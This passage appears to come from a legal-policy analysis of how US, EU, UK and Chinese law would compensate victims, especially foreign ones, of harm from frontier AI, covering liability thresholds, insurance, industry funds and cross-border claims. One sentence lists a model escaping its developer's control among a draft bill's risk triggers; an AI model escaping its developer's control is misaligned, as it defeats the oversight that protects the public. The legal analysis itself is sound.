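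Safety bills also tend to set a much higher threshold than the principles. Under a draft that Anthropic has shared with Congress, the government could ask a judge to block a model only if it foreseeably threatened, in the near future, to cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An accident that killed 30 people abroad and did $900 million of damage would fall below both numbers, though it would easily count as "significant" under the principles. A high threshold is reasonable for stopping a product's release but would be a poor one for compensation.

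The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws. The companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and provides no compensation (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

In October the White House went further and ordered frontier companies to disclose known incidents immediately and help affected organisations repair the damage. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) calls this the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of the companies. The order resembles the response measures in Principle 5, but helping organisations repair the damage does not compensate them for their losses.

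### The United Kingdom and China

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, has published a legal statement on unintended harm from AI, an expert opinion that does not bind the courts. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the statement's conclusion that English law is flexible enough to handle such harm, mainly through contract and negligence. Someone injured in another country usually has no contract with the developer, so they would mainly have to rely on negligence.

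The Taskforce thinks a developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses. It accepts that a developer might be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it knew that its model could do certain kinds of harm and left out suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer who knows that some buyers will commit crimes.

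A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with a knife because misusing an AI model can do far more harm. This is persuasive for a model that its developer has placed in the highest category of cyber danger. But the firm still expects a duty of care to remain very rare, because English courts are reluctant to make anyone liable to an unlimited class of people.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car. English courts are unlikely to cover other AI by creating a strict liability rule for dangerous activities. In the *Cambridge Water* case of 1994, the House of Lords declined to create general strict liability for especially hazardous operations and left the matter to Parliament. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed on 8 October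 2026 to treat software and AI as products. Its final report is not due until late 2027, according to Legal 500.

China's Civil Code has broader rules as written. Article 1202 makes producers liable for harm from defective products, and Article 1236 makes anyone who carries on a highly dangerous operation liable for the harm it causes. Article 1236 is very close to Principle 4, but the code does not mention AI, and its examples of dangerous operations include nuclear facilities, explosives and high-voltage equipment. In an early case about false information from a chatbot, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service instead of a product and required proof of fault.

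The Hangzhou case concerned a chatbot that made a mistake about a university. An agent that wrecks machinery is more like a dangerous operation, so the case does not settle how Chinese law would treat such an agent. Chinese legal scholars published drafts of a general AI law in 2024, but these have no official status.

### Insurance, funds and backstops

The four jurisdictions differ much less on the three tests about money. The Product Liability Directive makes companies liable but does not require them to carry insurance. The same is true of English negligence law, American state tort law and the general liability rules of China's Civil Code.

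Lawmakers have shown they can require insurance for a particular use of AI. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must pay victims of an accident the car causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims therefore do not have to investigate the software before they are paid. The scheme was fairly easy to create because drivers already had to buy insurance. Frontier developers have no compulsory insurance that lawmakers could extend in the same way. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at an October event in Congress discussed compulsory insurance based on the American nuclear scheme, but this is only a proposal.

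Article 8(5) of the directive lets member states use or create compensation schemes for victims who go unpaid because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. These schemes should preferably not use public money, which is why the table lists a backstop from the state's budget as "discouraged" rather than prohibited. The schemes correspond roughly to the industry fund in Principle 4(4), except that the directive doesn't require states to provide one.

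### Can foreign victims use these laws?

Foreign victims can generally sue a company in its home courts, but in some countries the court may decline the case in favor of a court elsewhere. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Owusu v Jackson* in 2005 that a court in the defendant's home state could not decline a case on the ground that a court outside Europe would be more suitable. This comes close to meeting Principle 6, but most frontier developers are not European.

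American courts are less reliable for foreign claimants. The Supreme Court held in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's. If factory owners in Ohio and Kenya brought the same claim against a developer in California, a judge might therefore keep only the Ohio case. That would be hard to reconcile with Principle 6(2).

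English courts can also send cases abroad, but they have been willing to consider duties to people in other countries. In *Begum v Maran*, the Court of Appeal held that a company arguably owed a duty over the dangers of a Bangladeshi shipbreaking yard after selling a ship that was likely to end up there. Chinese law gives foreigners the same procedural rights as citizens, unless their own country restricts Chinese litigants.

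A foreign victim who can sue in the developer's home country may still not benefit from that country's liability law. Courts generally apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, a rule Tran lists among the obstacles to cross-border compensation. If the Kenyan factory owner sued a French developer in Paris, the court would usually apply Kenyan law, even if France had made AI developers strictly liable. American courts also presume that a federal statute covers only domestic matters unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so a bill such as the AI LEAD Act might not protect people injured abroad.

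### What would a state have to enact?

Principle 8(1) asks each state to adopt the laws and regulations that carry out the other principles. For frontier AI, a single statute could do most of this. It would need to:

1. cover dangerous activities by their risk, including training and internal use, and not only products on the market;
2. make the developer liable without proof of fault or defect, and let companies and public bodies claim as well as individuals;
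3. forbid a developer to run a covered model without a fixed amount of insurance or other security, and let victims claim from the insurer directly;
4. create an industry fund, and name the public body that decides whether to add money when the fund runs out;
5. apply to damage abroad, and stop courts from dismissing foreign claims that they would hear from a local victim.

Some of the wording already exists in draft bills. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, would make developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Another of its model bills would treat frontier models as products and allow victims to hold several companies jointly liable. This second bill would exempt a developer if somebody else had substantially altered its model, which could be a serious gap when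 a model's weights are released.

The fifth provision is the easiest to overlook, but without it the statute could pass the first four tests and still leave foreign victims to rely on the law of their own country.

A statute can settle what happens in one country's courts, but it cannot make another country recognise their judgments or contribute to a shared fund. That takes a specific agreement of the kind Principle 7(1) encourages. An agreement on AI would have to decide which government acts when the developer and the servers are in different countries, and which court handles the claims. Principle 8(3) also contains a general duty to cooperate, modelled on the Kiev Protocol. The International Law Commission warned in its commentary that without suitable national laws, victims could be "left without adequate recourse".

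### Why would a state protect foreigners?

As in other hazardous industries, a government acting alone would bear the cost of such a law, while other countries would receive much of the benefit. In the earlier example of a $300 billion disaster, the average loss is $30 million a year, and a precaution costing $10 million a year removes the risk. Suppose two countries each have one developer that creates this risk and would buy the precaution if it were liable, and that a tenth of the damage each developer might cause would be at home and the rest in the other country.

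If only one country passes the law, its developer spends $10 million a year and its people avoid an average loss of $3 million. The other country avoids $27 million and spends nothing. If both pass the law, each spends $10 million and avoids $30 million. Both would be better off than if neither passed it, but each would do better if only the other did.

An agreement could solve this problem between countries in similar positions, but most countries have no frontier developer and so cannot offer the United States or China equal protection in return. They may not press for compensation either. The International Law Commission noted that after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, several European states compensated their own nationals and reserved the right to claim against the Soviet Union, but made no formal claims.

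A government with a large market can also protect its people by making foreign companies liable for what they sell there. The EU's Product Liability Directive does this, and it also lets victims claim against an importer or a European representative. The EU does not need American consent for this. But people in a small country whose market developers can ignore get no such protection, which is why the principles give the task of protecting victims to the State of origin.

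Domestic politics may be a better source of such laws than concern for foreigners. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A legislature that makes developers liable to its own voters could extend the law to victims abroad with a short clause. Developers would probably resist that clause, because insurers would charge for the additional risk, and in the example nine-tenths of the expected damage is abroad.
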